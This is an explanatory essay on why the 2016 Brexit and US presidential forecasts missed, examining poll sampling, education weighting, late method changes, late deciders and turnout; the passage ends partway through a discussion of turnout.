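# Why forecasters missed Brexit and Trump in 2016, and what the misses show about predicting abrupt change

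## The two votes and the forecasts made for them

On 23 June 2016, the United Kingdom voted in a referendum to leave rather than remain in the European Union (EU), whose predecessor it had joined in 1973. On 8 November, the Republican Donald Trump beat the Democrat Hillary Clinton in the US presidential election. Nearly everyone who published a forecast had favoured Remain and Clinton, some slightly and others with near-certainty. Pollsters, statisticians and political scientists have argued ever since about how bad those forecasts were.

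### The results

The referendum had the simpler arithmetic of the two votes, since the side with more votes nationwide won. The BBC's *EU Referendum results* page lists 17,410,742 votes for Leave and 16,141,241 for Remain, or 51.9% against 48.1%, on a turnout of 72.2%. Leave won by 3.8 percentage points. If about 635,000 Leave voters, fewer than one in fifty of all those who voted, had chosen Remain instead, Remain would have won.

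Americans choose their president through the Electoral College, a body of 538 electors. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and Washington, D.C., has three. According to the US government's guide, *Electoral College*, 48 states and Washington give all their electors to the candidate who gets the most votes there, and a candidate needs at least 270 electors to win.

Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 points, with 65,844,954 votes (48.2%) to Trump's 62,979,879 (46.1%), according to the certified totals in Fox Business' *Clinton Ends Up With 2.9 Million More Votes Than Trump* (2016). But the state results gave Trump 306 electors and Clinton 232. Seven electors then voted for other people, so the official count in the National Archives' *2016 Electoral College Results* is 304 to 227.

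Trump won the presidency by winning Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which had voted Democratic in the previous six presidential elections. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, by Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues on a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, put his combined lead in the three states at 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million. He led by 0.23% in Michigan, 0.72% in Pennsylvania and 0.77% in Wisconsin, according to the Federal Election Commission's *2016 Electoral Vote Distribution*. The three states had 46 electors. Trump had 260 without them, so he needed only one of the three, while Clinton needed all three.

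### Polls, averages and win probabilities

Pollsters ask a sample of people how they intend to vote and use the answers to estimate support in the whole electorate. They usually weight the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. A poll measures opinion on the days of the interviews rather than forecasting the result. Kennedy and colleagues quote the late pollster Andrew Kohut on this distinction: "I'm not a handicapper, I'm a measurer."

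A polling average combines recent polls into one estimate. The simplest kind is a plain mean, which the research site What UK Thinks calculated for the referendum. The final version of its *EU Referendum Poll of Polls* (2016) averaged the six latest polls, four online and two by telephone, with interviews between 16 and 22 June. Other averages also correct for differences between polling firms. Averaging reduces the chance variation in single polls but does not remove an error that most of the polls share.

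People often confuse a win probability, the chance that one side wins, with a share of the vote. On the evening before the referendum, the political scientists Stephen Fisher and Rosalind Shorrocks averaged every usable forecast they knew of. *Final combined EU Referendum forecast* (Fisher and Shorrocks, 2016), published on the site ElectionsEtc, gave Remain 53.3% of the vote and a 66.5% chance of winning. That left Leave with a one-in-three chance, but anyone who mistook 66.5% for a vote share would have expected a Remain landslide.

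Both numbers can describe the same race because a share forecast is a best guess, and the win probability depends on how wrong that guess might be. If the possible results form a bell curve around 53.3% with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 2 points, Remain's win probability is about 95%. With the same best guess, a spread of 4 points lowers the probability to about 80%, and a spread of nearly 8 points lowers it to 66.5%. Fisher and Shorrocks calculated each number separately, as a plain mean of the forecasts that supplied it, so the 8-point spread is only an illustration.

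The two best-known American forecasters were Nate Silver, who ran the site FiveThirtyEight, and Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who ran the Princeton Election Consortium. Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) reported on election day that both had Clinton about 3 points ahead in the national polls and expected her to win 302 and 307 electors respectively. Yet Silver put her chance of winning in the low 70s and Wang put it above 99%, because they disagreed about how far the polls could be off.

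A forecast of "90%" also needs interpreting, because each election happens only once. The blog post *Election surprise, and Three ways of thinking about probability* (2016) gives a standard answer, which is to treat the election as one of a group of similar elections. A favourite at 66.5% should then lose about one such election in three. It is harder to say whether a single result can test the forecast.

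### The final forecasts

The American figures for FiveThirtyEight, Daily Kos and HuffPost come from BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016), which ranks a group of forecasts by the chance they gave Trump. The Princeton and New York Times figures come from Quanta Magazine. Business Insider reported the betting figure on election morning, from Betfair, an exchange whose customers bet against one another. HuffPost also announced its number in *It’s Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016), in which its polling team wrote that Trump had "essentially no path" to an Electoral College victory.

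| Forecast | Chance for the favourite | Chance for the eventual winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Referendum, 22 June** | **Remain** | **Leave** | |
| Betting markets (bookmakers) | 76.7% | 23.3% | Fisher and Shorrocks |
| Volunteer forecasters | 74.0% | 26.0% | Fisher and Shorrocks |
| Prediction markets | 73.4% | 26.6% | Fisher and Shorrocks |
| Models based on polls | 68.5% | 31.5% | Fisher and Shorrocks |
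| Experts | 62.0% | 38.0% | Fisher and Shorrocks |
| Polls alone | 55.6% | 44.4% | Fisher and Shorrocks |
| The public's own expectations | 55.2% | 44.8% | Fisher and Shorrocks |
| Combined forecast | 66.5% | 33.5% | Fisher and Shorrocks |
| **Presidency, 8 November** | **Clinton** | **Trump** | |
| Princeton Election Consortium | over 99% | under 1% | Quanta Magazine |
| HuffPost | 98.2% | 1.7% | HuffPost, BuzzFeed News |
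| Daily Kos | 92% | 8% | BuzzFeed News |
| The New York Times | about 85% | about 15% | Quanta Magazine |
| Betting market (Betfair) | 78% | 21% | Business Insider |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 29% | BuzzFeed News |

Some of these probabilities are proportions of people or polls. For the public's 55.2%, Fisher and Shorrocks took surveys asking people who would win, split the don't-knows evenly, and treated the percentage expecting Remain as a probability. For the polls, they used the proportion of recent polls that had Remain ahead, which they call a "pseudo probability". The volunteers' 74.0% combines forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with readers who entered a sweepstake run by The Times. For the sweepstake entrants, the probability is the proportion who predicted a Remain share above 50%. Only the experts answered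 a survey that asked them directly for a probability.

The American figures also vary by source and date. BuzzFeed News lists Daily Kos at 8% for Trump, but the last forecast that the model's builder posted before the vote, Votamatic's *Final 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016), has 12%. Wang's Princeton forecast is famous for giving Clinton 99%, but on the morning of the election his *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) gave her 93% under a revised assumption about polling error. Betting prices changed daily, and *The Odds on Clinton, Trump* (Murray, 2016), a Fortune column from the day before the vote, had Clinton at more than 80%. These differences don't change the ranking much. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump the best chance of any forecast in the table, and even there he was clearly less likely to win than Clinton.

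Forecasters were far more confident about Clinton than about Remain. No row in the referendum half of the table gives Leave less than 23%. In the American half, Trump's chances range from 29% down to very small probabilities such as HuffPost's 1.7%, or about one in sixty.

Measured in votes, by contrast, the Brexit error was larger. The combined Remain share of 53.3% was 5.2 points too high. The US national polls had Clinton ahead by 3.2 points on average, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. Kennedy and colleagues rank these national polls among the most accurate since 1936 and find the serious errors in state polls, above all in the Upper Midwest.

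The polls themselves also pointed to closer contests than most of the forecasts did. John Curtice, president of the British Polling Council, said after the vote that the polls' central message had been "a close referendum that neither side could be sure of winning", the Council reported, though he accepted that the pollsters had overestimated Remain. In America, Kennedy and colleagues note, the final state averages on the site RealClearPolitics implied 272 electors for Clinton and 266 for Trump, a lead that one state could have reversed. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett concluded in Chance's *Epic Fail?* that the public should have paid more attention to the polls rather than less. That is fair criticism of anyone who took Clinton's victory as settled, but a bit generous to the state polls, which had Clinton ahead in all three states that decided the election.

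### Small shifts and a large break

Discontinuous change is a break with the existing arrangement or trend that happens in one step. Britain leaving the EU after 43 years of membership plainly qualifies, at least as a decision. Trump's victory is a less clear case, since American voters often replace one party with the other after two terms. It was a break because he was the first president never to have held public office or a senior military post.

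Neither result required a large shift in opinion. What UK Thinks' *During the campaign, have you changed your mind* (2016) reports the answers to a question the polling firm YouGov asked in mid-June 2016, before the referendum. In the poll that finished on 17 June, 61% had backed the same side throughout the campaign, 4% had switched from Remain to Leave, and 4% had switched from Leave to Remain. A further 7% had started out undecided and settled on Leave, while 6% had started out undecided and settled on Remain. These changes gave Leave a net gain of about one point.

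The polls were stable during the campaign but not in the years before it. The Independent reported in June that six recent polls averaged 50% for each side, whereas Remain had led by 10 points a year earlier. In the Ipsos series collected by What UK Thinks (2016), which covers 1977 to February 2016, the share wanting to stay in was as low as 26% in 1980 and as high as 63% at its peak. Although the polls barely moved in the final fortnight, the long series gave forecasters good reason to think British opinion on Europe could change.

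The day after the US election, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) pointed out in *Explanations for that shocking 2% shift* that Mitt Romney had lost in 2012 with 48% of the two-party vote (the votes for the two main parties only) and that Trump had won with nearly 50%, a shift of about two points. Gelman was working from an early count in which Clinton led by only 200,000 votes. In the final totals, Trump's two-party share was 48.9%, so the national shift was closer to one point than two. Wang (2016), in *Politics & Polls #20*, judged the voting patterns nearly identical to those of 2012, apart from a few upsets in close Rust Belt states.

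Under a winner-takes-all rule, a side gains nothing as its support climbs from 45% to 49%, then wins everything once it takes the lead. Remain got 48.1% of the vote and lost outright. In Michigan, a lead of less than a quarter of a point gave Trump all 16 electors. A miss of one or two points is respectable by polling standards, but it can still lead forecasters to pick the wrong winner.

### Three meanings of status quo bias

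Many commentators blame the 2016 misses on "status quo bias", but the phrase covers three different things, and only one of them is a fault in forecasting.

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the term "status quo bias" in 1988 to describe people's tendency to stick with the option they already have more often than its merits justify, for example by staying in an old health plan when a newer one suits them better. The term concerns what people choose for themselves and does not involve polls or predictions.

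Pollsters use the term "swing to the status quo" when a referendum produces less support for change than the polls suggested, and they were looking out for one in 2016. Fortune (2016) quoted Anthony Wells of YouGov, who thought the race too close to call but saw opinion drifting to Remain. He pointed out that earlier referendums had also moved late towards the status quo. Andrew Hawkins, chairman of the polling firm ComRes, told reporters that the final week had brought the expected boost for the status quo, according to DW's *'Remain' boosted by late polls in Brexit vote*. An attachment to the familiar might be one cause of such a swing, but whatever the cause, anyone can check whether swings happen by comparing polls with results in past referendums.

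Status quo bias in forecasting means giving change a lower probability than the evidence supports. It is an error by the forecaster and is hard to prove. Someone who lowered their estimate of Leave's chances in June 2016 because earlier referendums had swung towards the status quo was making an inference about voters. That adjustment was biased only if the record of those referendums was too weak to justify its size.

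The clearest candidate for a missed forecast on the American side came more than a year before the election. According to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016), Silver put Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% in August 2015 and at about 5% a month later. Trump won the nomination, but events with a 5% chance do happen, and one such event isn't enough to show that a forecaster was wrong.

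Gelman suspected that much of the shock in November came from how improbable a Trump presidency had been earlier in the race. In Gelman's view, Trump's chance of becoming president was very low two years before the vote. But a candidate with 48% of two-party support in the final polls had a reasonable chance of winning, so Gelman found it less surprising that Trump won than that he had become a contender.

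## How the referendum polls measured support for Leave

Eight polling firms published final referendum polls, and all eight overestimated Remain's share, by about four points on average. Some of the error came from who the pollsters reached, and some from how they handled the answers.

### From sample to headline figure

A telephone pollster calls randomly generated numbers and interviews whoever agrees to talk, which few people do. By 2015, Martin Boon of the polling firm ICM needed 20,000 numbers to get 1,000 interviews, according to the statistics magazine Significance. An online pollster instead invites members of a panel who have signed up to take surveys for payment. YouGov's editor-in-chief said its panel had 600,000 members (Sayers, 2016, *The online polls were RIGHT, and other lessons from the referendum*). Neither method gives a random sample of voters, because telephone polls miss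 people who hang up and online polls miss people who would never join a panel.

Weighting corrects some of the imbalance in a poll's sample, but only for characteristics the pollster asks about. Most British firms weighted by factors that mattered in general elections, such as age, region, past vote and social grade (a classification by occupation). John Curtice wrote in The Conversation after the vote that general elections mainly set the middle class against the working class, while the referendum set social liberals against social conservatives. Education is a better indicator than class of whether someone is socially liberal or conservative, but not every pollster routinely asked about it.

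Most pollsters drop people who answer "don't know", which assumes that they will split like everyone else. Others try to work out which way these people lean. According to Significance, ORB gave three-quarters of its undecided voters to Remain, while ComRes and Populus allocated theirs based on what those voters thought leaving the EU would do. The choice matters in a close race. A poll with 45% for each side and 10% undecided comes out at 50–50 if the pollster drops the undecided, but at 52.5–47.5 for Remain if it splits them three to one.

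Finally, pollsters have to guess who will vote. People exaggerate how likely they are to vote, so YouGov (2016) built its referendum model on turnout patterns from the 2015 general election, and warned that "this is a key place where we might get things wrong". Turnout was higher than at any of the previous five general elections. The polling firm Ipsos MORI (now Ipsos) said that turnout seemed higher in areas that backed Leave than in Remain areas such as London.

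YouGov gave two accounts of how much this hurt its accuracy. In a statement printed by Research Live (2016), the firm blamed much of its final poll's error on a turnout model that relied partly on whether people had voted in 2015. Sayers, writing the same day, thought the turnout predictor on YouGov's website had been about right in adding a point or two to Leave. The model and the predictor may have been different tools. Turnout estimates can change a poll's result considerably. Daily Research News Online noted that Opinium's two-point Leave lead would have been seven points if it had factored in likelihood of voting.

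### The gap between telephone and online polls

By early 2016, telephone polls typically had Remain at around 60%, excluding don't-knows, while online polls had the two sides about level, according to Curtice (2016) in *Are Phone Polls More Accurate than Internet Polls in the EU Referendum?*. Weighting by age could not close this gap, because telephone polls found about 10 points more support for Remain than online polls did among both the young and the old.

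The average gap between telephone and online polls then narrowed. In March three telephone firms averaged 55% for Remain and three online firms 51%. In *How Leave Won the Battle but Remain May Still Win the War*, Curtice (2016) reports that by polling day the telephone polls averaged 52.5% and the online polls 50%, excluding Populus. But the two methods could still give very different results within a single firm. The British Polling Council recorded that BMG ran one poll of each kind between 10 and 15 June and got 53% for Remain by telephone and 44% online.

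Anyone choosing between telephone and online polls had the 2015 general election in mind. The final polls that year had the Conservatives and Labour level on 34%, but the Conservatives won by 38% to 31%, according to the British Polling Council's *How Have The Polls Changed Since 2015?* An independent inquiry under the social statistician Patrick Sturgis blamed unrepresentative samples rather than either way of interviewing. The telephone and online forecasts had been almost identical, as Mortimore, Baines and colleagues (2017) point out in *BPC/MRS Enquiry into Election Polling 2015*. Even so, online polls took much of the criticism, and some commentators came to prefer telephone polls.

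The best-known argument for telephone polling came in March 2016 from *Polls apart*, a joint study by Number Cruncher Politics and the polling firm Populus, based on telephone and online polls run side by side. In late February, the telephone poll had Remain ahead by 48% to 37%, while the online poll had Leave ahead by 45% to 39%. *Polls apart* attributed about a third of the gap between the two polls to how they handled "don't know" answers. Online polls usually display "don't know" as an option and telephone polls usually don't offer it, and Remain did better when it was missing or less visible.

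They attributed the rest to the two methods reaching different people. To test this, they asked respondents about racial equality, gender equality and national identity, then weighted both samples to match the British Election Study, an academic survey that interviews a random sample face to face. In the March polls, the weighting cut the difference between the two Remain leads from 11 points to three.

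Curtice was not persuaded that this favoured telephone polls. Survation had found similar numbers of don't-knows online and by telephone, but still had Remain 10 points higher by telephone. ORB's online polls offered no "don't know" option, yet averaged only 51% for Remain. The telephone sample was also slightly further than the online one from the British Election Study on social attitudes, in the liberal direction. People may also give more liberal answers to a human interviewer than to a screen. If so, the online sample was less short of liberals than the study assumed, and weighting it to match face-to-face answers would have given Remain voters too much weight.

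The Conversation's *Can you trust the EU referendum polls?*, published before the vote, used the British Election Study as a benchmark for polls on the EU question. In mid-2015 the study had Remain ahead by 17 points, while online polls had it ahead by seven and telephone polls by 31. The study's result was somewhat closer to the online polls.

In this vote, online polls came closer to the result than telephone polls. Over the last four weeks, telephone polls gave Remain an average lead of 2.7 points and online polls gave Leave an average lead of 1.8, according to Sayers. Leave won by 3.8, so the telephone polls were out by 6.5 points on the lead and the online polls by two. Sayers had an interest in this conclusion because YouGov polls online, but his figures fit those of the academics who later analysed the polls.

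### Too many graduates

YouGov had criticized *Polls apart* a month before the vote. *Revealed*, an article by YouGov's chief innovations officer (Morris, 2016), reported that 44% of the people Populus interviewed by telephone in February, and 46% in March, had a degree. The true figure for people aged 16 to 65 was between 27% and 33%. Graduates in the March poll backed Remain by 59% to 26%, so including too many of them would inflate Remain's lead. Morris estimated that the right number of graduates would cut the lead from 11 points to between one and four in February, and from 14 to between seven and nine in March.

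YouGov then commissioned its own telephone poll, spread over two weeks with repeated calls to people who didn't answer. It had Leave ahead by three points, and a simultaneous online poll had Leave ahead by two.

Matt Singh, who founded Number Cruncher Politics and co-wrote *Polls apart*, had the underlying data, which YouGov did not. When he weighted the March poll by education, Remain's lead fell only from 14 points to 11. Pollsters usually adjust a sample so that its totals match the population on each characteristic separately, without matching every combination of them. After Populus had weighted by past vote, class and other characteristics, the surplus graduates were unusually favourable to Leave for graduates, and the non-graduates were unusually favourable to Remain for non-graduates. Giving graduates less weight and non-graduates more therefore changed the result less than the headline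 difference between the two groups would suggest.

Singh also found that only 7% of the interviews in YouGov's telephone poll took place at weekends, and that its raw sample had too many people over 65 and too few in London. The Conversation's article pointed out that Populus's online poll in February had the same surplus of graduates as its telephone poll and still put Leave ahead, which weakens Morris's case more than Singh's findings do.

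Having too many graduates in their samples probably made the telephone polls too favourable to Remain, but by Singh's figures this added three points to Remain's lead, or about a point and a half to its share, which isn't enough to explain the gap. Ipsos MORI had started weighting by education before its final poll, which still put Remain four points too high. By 2017 YouGov, ORB and TNS (renamed Kantar) were weighting by education too. Many American state pollsters had also failed to do so in 2016.

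### The final polls, firm by firm

The table uses the British Polling Council's figures, which leave out don't-knows, and compares each Remain share with the actual 48%. The last column is Curtice's polling-day estimate of how much each firm's late decisions about method had added to Remain's share. TNS published 41% for Remain, 43% for Leave and 16% undecided or not voting. The Council omitted that poll because the firm had neither removed nor reallocated the 16%. The TNS row excludes the 16%, which gives 49% for Remain and 51% for Leave.

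| Firm | Method | Sample | Remain | Leave | Error in Remain's share | Added by late decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNS (recalculated) | online | 2,320 | 49 | 51 | +1 | 3 |
| Opinium | online | 3,011 | 49 | 51 | +1 | none listed |
| Survation | telephone | 1,003 | 51 | 49 | +3 | none listed |
| YouGov | online | 3,766 | 51 | 49 | +3 | 1 |
| Ipsos MORI | telephone | 1,592 | 52 | 48 | +4 | 1 |
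| ComRes | telephone | 1,032 | 54 | 46 | +6 | 1 |
| ORB | telephone | 877 | 54 | 46 | +6 | 2 |
| Populus | online | 4,740 | 55 | 45 | +7 | 2–3 |

(The Council's own table gives Survation's error as 2. But 51 minus 48 is 3, and the Council's average error of 4.3 only works with a 3.)

Populus had the largest sample and the worst poll. Interviewing more people reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a sample or an adjustment that leans one way. Populus also narrows the online polls' advantage over telephone polls. With it, the four online polls overstated Remain by three points on average, against almost five for the four telephone polls. Without it, the online error falls below two. Sayers left Populus out of YouGov's averages because it had weighted by social attitudes, a method he thought bizarre. But Opinium's *EU Referendum result* describes weighting by social attitudes too, and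 Opinium came closest of the seven firms on the Council's list.

Sources differ on whether one, two or three final polls had Leave ahead. The Council counts only Opinium. Curtice also includes TNS, and he counts one poll as a draw, presumably Survation or YouGov, which the Council lists at 51–49. Significance adds ICM to those two Leave leads. ICM isn't on the Council's list because it had no poll with interviews in the last four days.

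Leave did better in polls across the whole campaign than in the final polls. The British Polling Council reported that of the 34 polls taken during the official campaign, from 27 May to 22 June, 17 had Leave ahead, 14 had Remain ahead and three were tied.

### The late changes of method

Part of that improvement came from the pollsters' own methods. Shortly before their final polls, five firms changed how they weighted their data, estimated turnout or treated don't-knows. Populus made similar choices, though it had no recent poll to compare with. All six firms' decisions raised Remain's share. ORB, for instance, split undecided voters three to one in favor of Remain, in effect assuming a swing to the status quo.

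Curtice later calculated that the eight final polls averaged 52% for Remain and would have averaged 50% without the pollsters' late adjustments. He concluded that the adjustments may have caused at least half of the error. His own firm-by-firm list suggests about a third. Subtracting the last column of the table from the Remain shares gives an average of about 50.6%, so the adjustments would account for 1.3 points of a 3.8-point error. All these figures are rounded, so the true proportion could be a third or a half.

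The changes brought TNS closer to the result but moved the other five firms further away. Without its adjustment, TNS would have had Remain on about 46%, two points too low. Even without their adjustments, three of the other five, ORB, ComRes and Populus, would have had Remain four or five points too high.

Curtice warned on polling day that some of Remain's apparent recovery came from changes in the pollsters' methods. Excluding the effect of these changes, he found that Remain had gained perhaps one or two points since the previous week, and that every firm showed a substantial swing to Leave since mid-May. The Conversation's earlier article had raised the related worry of herding, in which pollsters who keep adjusting their methods during a campaign can end up closer to each other without getting closer to the truth.

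### Did Leave lead all along?

After the vote, the political scientists Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley made the much stronger claim that Leave had been ahead the whole time from 11 January to 22 June 2016. They analysed 121 polls from that period, 81 online and 40 by telephone, and estimated that the lead ranged from 0.39 points on 4 February to 13.2 points on 12 June.

The model has two parts. In the first, a poll's result equals true support on that day, plus a fixed error specific to the firm (its "house effect"), plus chance variation. In the second, true support on any day equals the previous day's support plus a small random step. Fitting both parts together separates changes in opinion from differences between firms. TNS had the smallest estimated house effect, overstating Remain by 2.24 points, followed by ICM (2.71) and YouGov (3.24). ComRes had the largest, at 6.72.

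But the polls alone cannot determine the level of support. If true support for Remain were three points higher on every day, and every firm's error three points lower, the model would fit the polls exactly as well. Modellers usually set the level either by assuming that the firms' errors cancel out or by making support on the last day equal the actual result. Clarke and colleagues do not say which they did, but they almost certainly used the result. Every firm, even the best, overstated Remain, and errors that cancel out cannot all point the same way.

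That makes it an explanation after the event. Clarke and colleagues suggest that observers who had used a statistical model of the polls "might not have been surprised" by Brexit. I don't think that follows, because nobody had the result to put into the model on 22 June. A model that instead assumed the firms' errors cancelled out would have shown roughly what the average poll showed, a close race.

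Even as an explanation, the model depends on each firm's error staying the same for five months, but the gap between telephone and online polls changed over that time. In February telephone polls had Remain at about 60% and online polls at about 50%. Subtracting typical house effects, around six points for the telephone firms and three for the online ones, leaves Remain on 54% by telephone and 47% online. These corrected figures put different sides ahead, and the model shows a Leave lead largely because two-thirds of its polls were online. The late changes of method also inflated the firms' errors just before the vote, so carrying those errors back to January subtracts too much from Remain.

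A Leave lead of 0.39 points in February is well within that uncertainty. The claim for the final month is stronger, because Leave was ahead in half of the published polls even before any correction. The 13-point lead on 12 June still looks too large, because it would have had to shrink by more than nine points in 11 days to match the result. Clarke and colleagues suggest the murder of the Labour MP Jo Cox on 16 June as a possible cause, but the Remain recovery that Curtice measured cut the lead by only two to four points.

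### A polling failure or a close race

The blog post *Brexit was not a polling failure* argues that the polls did not fail. When the result is 52% for Leave, a poll with Leave on 49% is more accurate than one with Leave on 56%, although only the second picks the winner. Even a perfect random sample of 1,000 people in an even race has a margin of error of about three points either way. The polls also came closer to the result than the alternatives did. In the figures that Fisher and Shorrocks collected, the polling averages pointed to 50.6% for Remain, the public's expectations to 52.0%, the betting markets to 53.3% and the experts to 55.1%.

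Curtice also blamed the audience. In *'Many people misread the polls' on Brexit*, he told Breitenbach (2016) that people looked at the polls that matched their hopes and ignored the rest. Sayers gave the example of a YouGov poll, published three days before the vote, that showed a two-point lead for Leave and that hardly anyone reported. At 10pm on polling day, YouGov's survey of people it had interviewed before put Remain at 52%, and news outlets around the world treated that as a prediction of victory.

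The House of Lords took the harsher view, and a report quoted in Significance's *Polling booths* included the referendum among the votes where the polls "called it wrong". There is good evidence for at least part of that charge, because all eight final polls overstated Remain. If each poll had been equally likely to miss in either direction, all eight would have missed the same way only about once in 128 tries. The polls shared an error that the margin of error does not explain.

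The referendum miss was about as large as the 2015 general election miss. The final polls were wrong by seven points on the Conservative lead in 2015 and by about eight points on the margin between Remain and Leave in 2016. The polling industry ordered an independent inquiry after the 2015 election but decided that the referendum did not justify one because it was a unique event. The 2015 polls had agreed with each other almost perfectly, whereas in 2016 a single firm could publish 53% and 44% for Remain in the same week.

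## How the American polls measured support for Trump

British pollsters decided against an inquiry into the referendum. In the United States, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) appointed a committee of 13 academics and working pollsters in the spring of 2016 to assess that year's polls. After Trump won, the committee took on the harder job of explaining why so many polls had understated his support. Several pollsters gave it raw data, but the firms that poll by automated call, with a recorded voice and keypad answers, did not. About 40% of state polls used that method at least in part.

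### The size and direction of the errors

Kennedy and colleagues measured the polls' error in two ways. The average error is the average distance between the lead in a poll and the lead in the vote, regardless of direction. The lean is the same average with direction included, so misses on opposite sides cancel out. If Clinton wins by 3 points and two polls have her ahead by 1 and by 5, the average error is 2 points and the lean is zero.

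National polls in 2016 had an average error of 2.2 points and leaned towards Clinton by 1.3 points. Their average error is 4.4 points since 1936 and 2.7 since 1992. State polls were much less accurate. In the last 13 days of the campaign, 423 state polls had an average error of 5.1 points and leaned towards Clinton by 3.0. The average error in state polls ranged from 3.2 to 4.6 points in the previous four presidential elections.

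The largest errors came mostly in states that neither side was fighting over. In the journal version of the inquiry, *An Evaluation of the 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) put the average error at 3.6 points in 13 battleground states and 6.5 points elsewhere. But the battleground polls overstated Clinton's margin by 2.3 points on average, and some of the worst were in states that decided the election. Wisconsin's polls in the final fortnight had her ahead by 2 to 12 points and overstated her margin by 6.5 points on average. The average overstatement was 4.2 points in Pennsylvania and 3.5 in Michigan. In Colorado and Nevada, the polls tended to overstate Trump's support.

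The gap between state and national polls was partly due to cost. A poll by professional telephone interviewers cost close to $100,000, while an online or automated one cost $5,000 to $15,000. Live telephone interviewers conducted 36% of the late national polls but only 18% of those in battleground states.

Analysts at The New York Times suggested that the national polls had been lucky, because errors in liberal, heavily Hispanic states offset errors in white working-class ones. Kennedy and colleagues rejected this after splitting four national polls by region, but their evidence is weak. One of the four had only 123 respondents in the Midwestern group, and two had finished interviewing about two weeks before the election. The ABC News/Washington Post poll fits the theory, because it overstated Trump's support by 2 points in the liberal states and understated it by 4 in the Midwest.

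### Late deciders

The exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted, asked when they had decided. The table shows their answers beside the lean of the polls, using the committee's figures. The fourth column shows how many points late deciders added to Trump's margin, compared with the margin among people who had decided earlier.

| Place | Voters who decided in the final week | Trump's lead among them | Effect on the lead | Polls' lean to Clinton |
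|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 14% | 29 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Pennsylvania | 15% | 17 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Michigan | 13% | 11 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Whole country | 13% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

On these figures, late deciders could account for about two-thirds of the error in Wisconsin, a little over half in Pennsylvania and two-fifths in Michigan. Florida's late deciders, 11% of its voters, also favoured Trump by 17 points. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that Clinton might have won Wisconsin and Florida if late deciders had split evenly. The two states' 39 electors would have taken her from 232 to 271 and made her president.

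If so, many polls were accurate when the interviews took place and missed the result because voters made up or changed their minds afterwards. The committee behind this finding included pollsters, who had an interest in it, and the finding depends on voters accurately remembering when they decided. Pew Research Center data also suggests this, without relying on those memories. Just after the election, Pew interviewed 1,254 voters whom it had already polled in August or October. Eleven per cent reported a vote that differed from their earlier answer, which is about the usual proportion. In the four previous elections such voters had split fairly evenly, and the widest gap was 7 points in George W. Bush's favour in 2000. In 2016 they favoured Trump by 16 points, and Clinton's lead in the whole group fell from 6 points to 4.

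That result comes from only 135 people who changed their answers, over a period of up to three months, and it can't separate people who decided late from people who had hidden their choice. The cause of the late movement is also uncertain. On 28 October the FBI's director, James Comey, announced a review of new evidence about Clinton's emails, and her campaign blamed the announcement for her defeat. In the committee's regression on national polls, the immediate damage was about 2 points and faded before election day. Her average lead in daily tracking polls had started shrinking several days before the announcement.

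### Too many graduates again

American graduates, like British ones, answer polls more readily than other people do, which can distort the lead a poll reports. Suppose that 40% of a state's voters have a degree and favour Clinton by 18 points, while the other 60% favour Trump by 12. The race is tied, because 0.4 × 18 and 0.6 × 12 both equal 7.2. But if half of a pollster's sample are graduates, the poll shows Clinton ahead by 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 12, or 3 points.

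The pollster can correct this by counting each graduate as 0.8 of a person (40 ÷ 50) and everyone else as 1.2 people (60 ÷ 50), which brings the lead back to zero. The size of the error is the surplus of graduates multiplied by the gap between the two groups, here 10% of 30 points, or 3 points. Real surpluses were larger. Kennedy and colleagues report that a Census Bureau survey put graduates at 38% of voters in Michigan and 36% in Pennsylvania. In the automated polls that published a figure, the share was 48% and 53% in Michigan and between 54% and 57% in Pennsylvania.

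A surplus of highly educated respondents does little harm to a poll when the voting gap between education groups is small, as it usually had been. In 2012 the least and most educated voters both favoured Barack Obama, while people in between split about evenly between him and Romney. Postgraduates, whom polls over-represented, were therefore decent stand-ins for the less educated people whom polls missed. In 2016 support for Clinton rose steadily with education, so postgraduates no longer voted like the people they were standing in for.

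Most state pollsters did not weight by education. Among final polls from the last two weeks of the campaign, 18% in Michigan, 27% in Wisconsin and 33% in Pennsylvania were weighted by education, compared with 52% of national polls. Many firms drew their samples from official lists of registered voters, which record age, sex and past turnout but not education. About half of the automated pollsters in those three states apparently never asked respondents about their education.

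Two university polls show how much leaving out education weights could skew a result. The University of New Hampshire's final poll had Clinton 11 points ahead in New Hampshire, which she won by 0.4. When weighted by education, the poll showed a tie. Michigan State University's poll had her 17 points ahead in Michigan, which she lost by 0.2, and weighting by education cut that lead to 10. Most of the Michigan State interviews took place before mid-October, so some of the remaining error probably reflects late movement to Trump.

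These polls were unusually bad to begin with, and they show how large the effect could be rather than its typical size. The committee tried to compare polls that weighted by education with polls that didn't, but had too little data to conclude much. In its one comparison of online firms, which covered seven contests, the two firms that didn't weight by education did about as well as the three that did. Automated polls also fit the theory poorly. Nearly all of those known to have sampled from voter lists didn't weight by education, yet polls that used only automated calls had the smallest average error in the battleground states, 2.7 points compared with 3.8 for live telephone polls. One possible reason is that automated calls mostly reach landlines and so miss younger and more Democratic voters, which may have offset the surplus of graduates. In 2008 and 2012, when Democratic turnout was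 higher, such polls had no advantage.

### Turnout and ballot order

Turnout changed in Trump's favour. Among African Americans, Clinton's strongest supporters, it fell by seven percentage points from 2012, according to the census survey that Kennedy and colleagues cite. A pollster who expected the 2012 electorate to return would have overstated her support. The clearest case is CNN's Florida poll, which matched the result almost exactly before any adjustment, with African Americans making up 10% of the sample. Weighting and turnout modelling raised their share to 14%, and because they favoured Clinton by 92 points, the published poll overstated her lead by several points.

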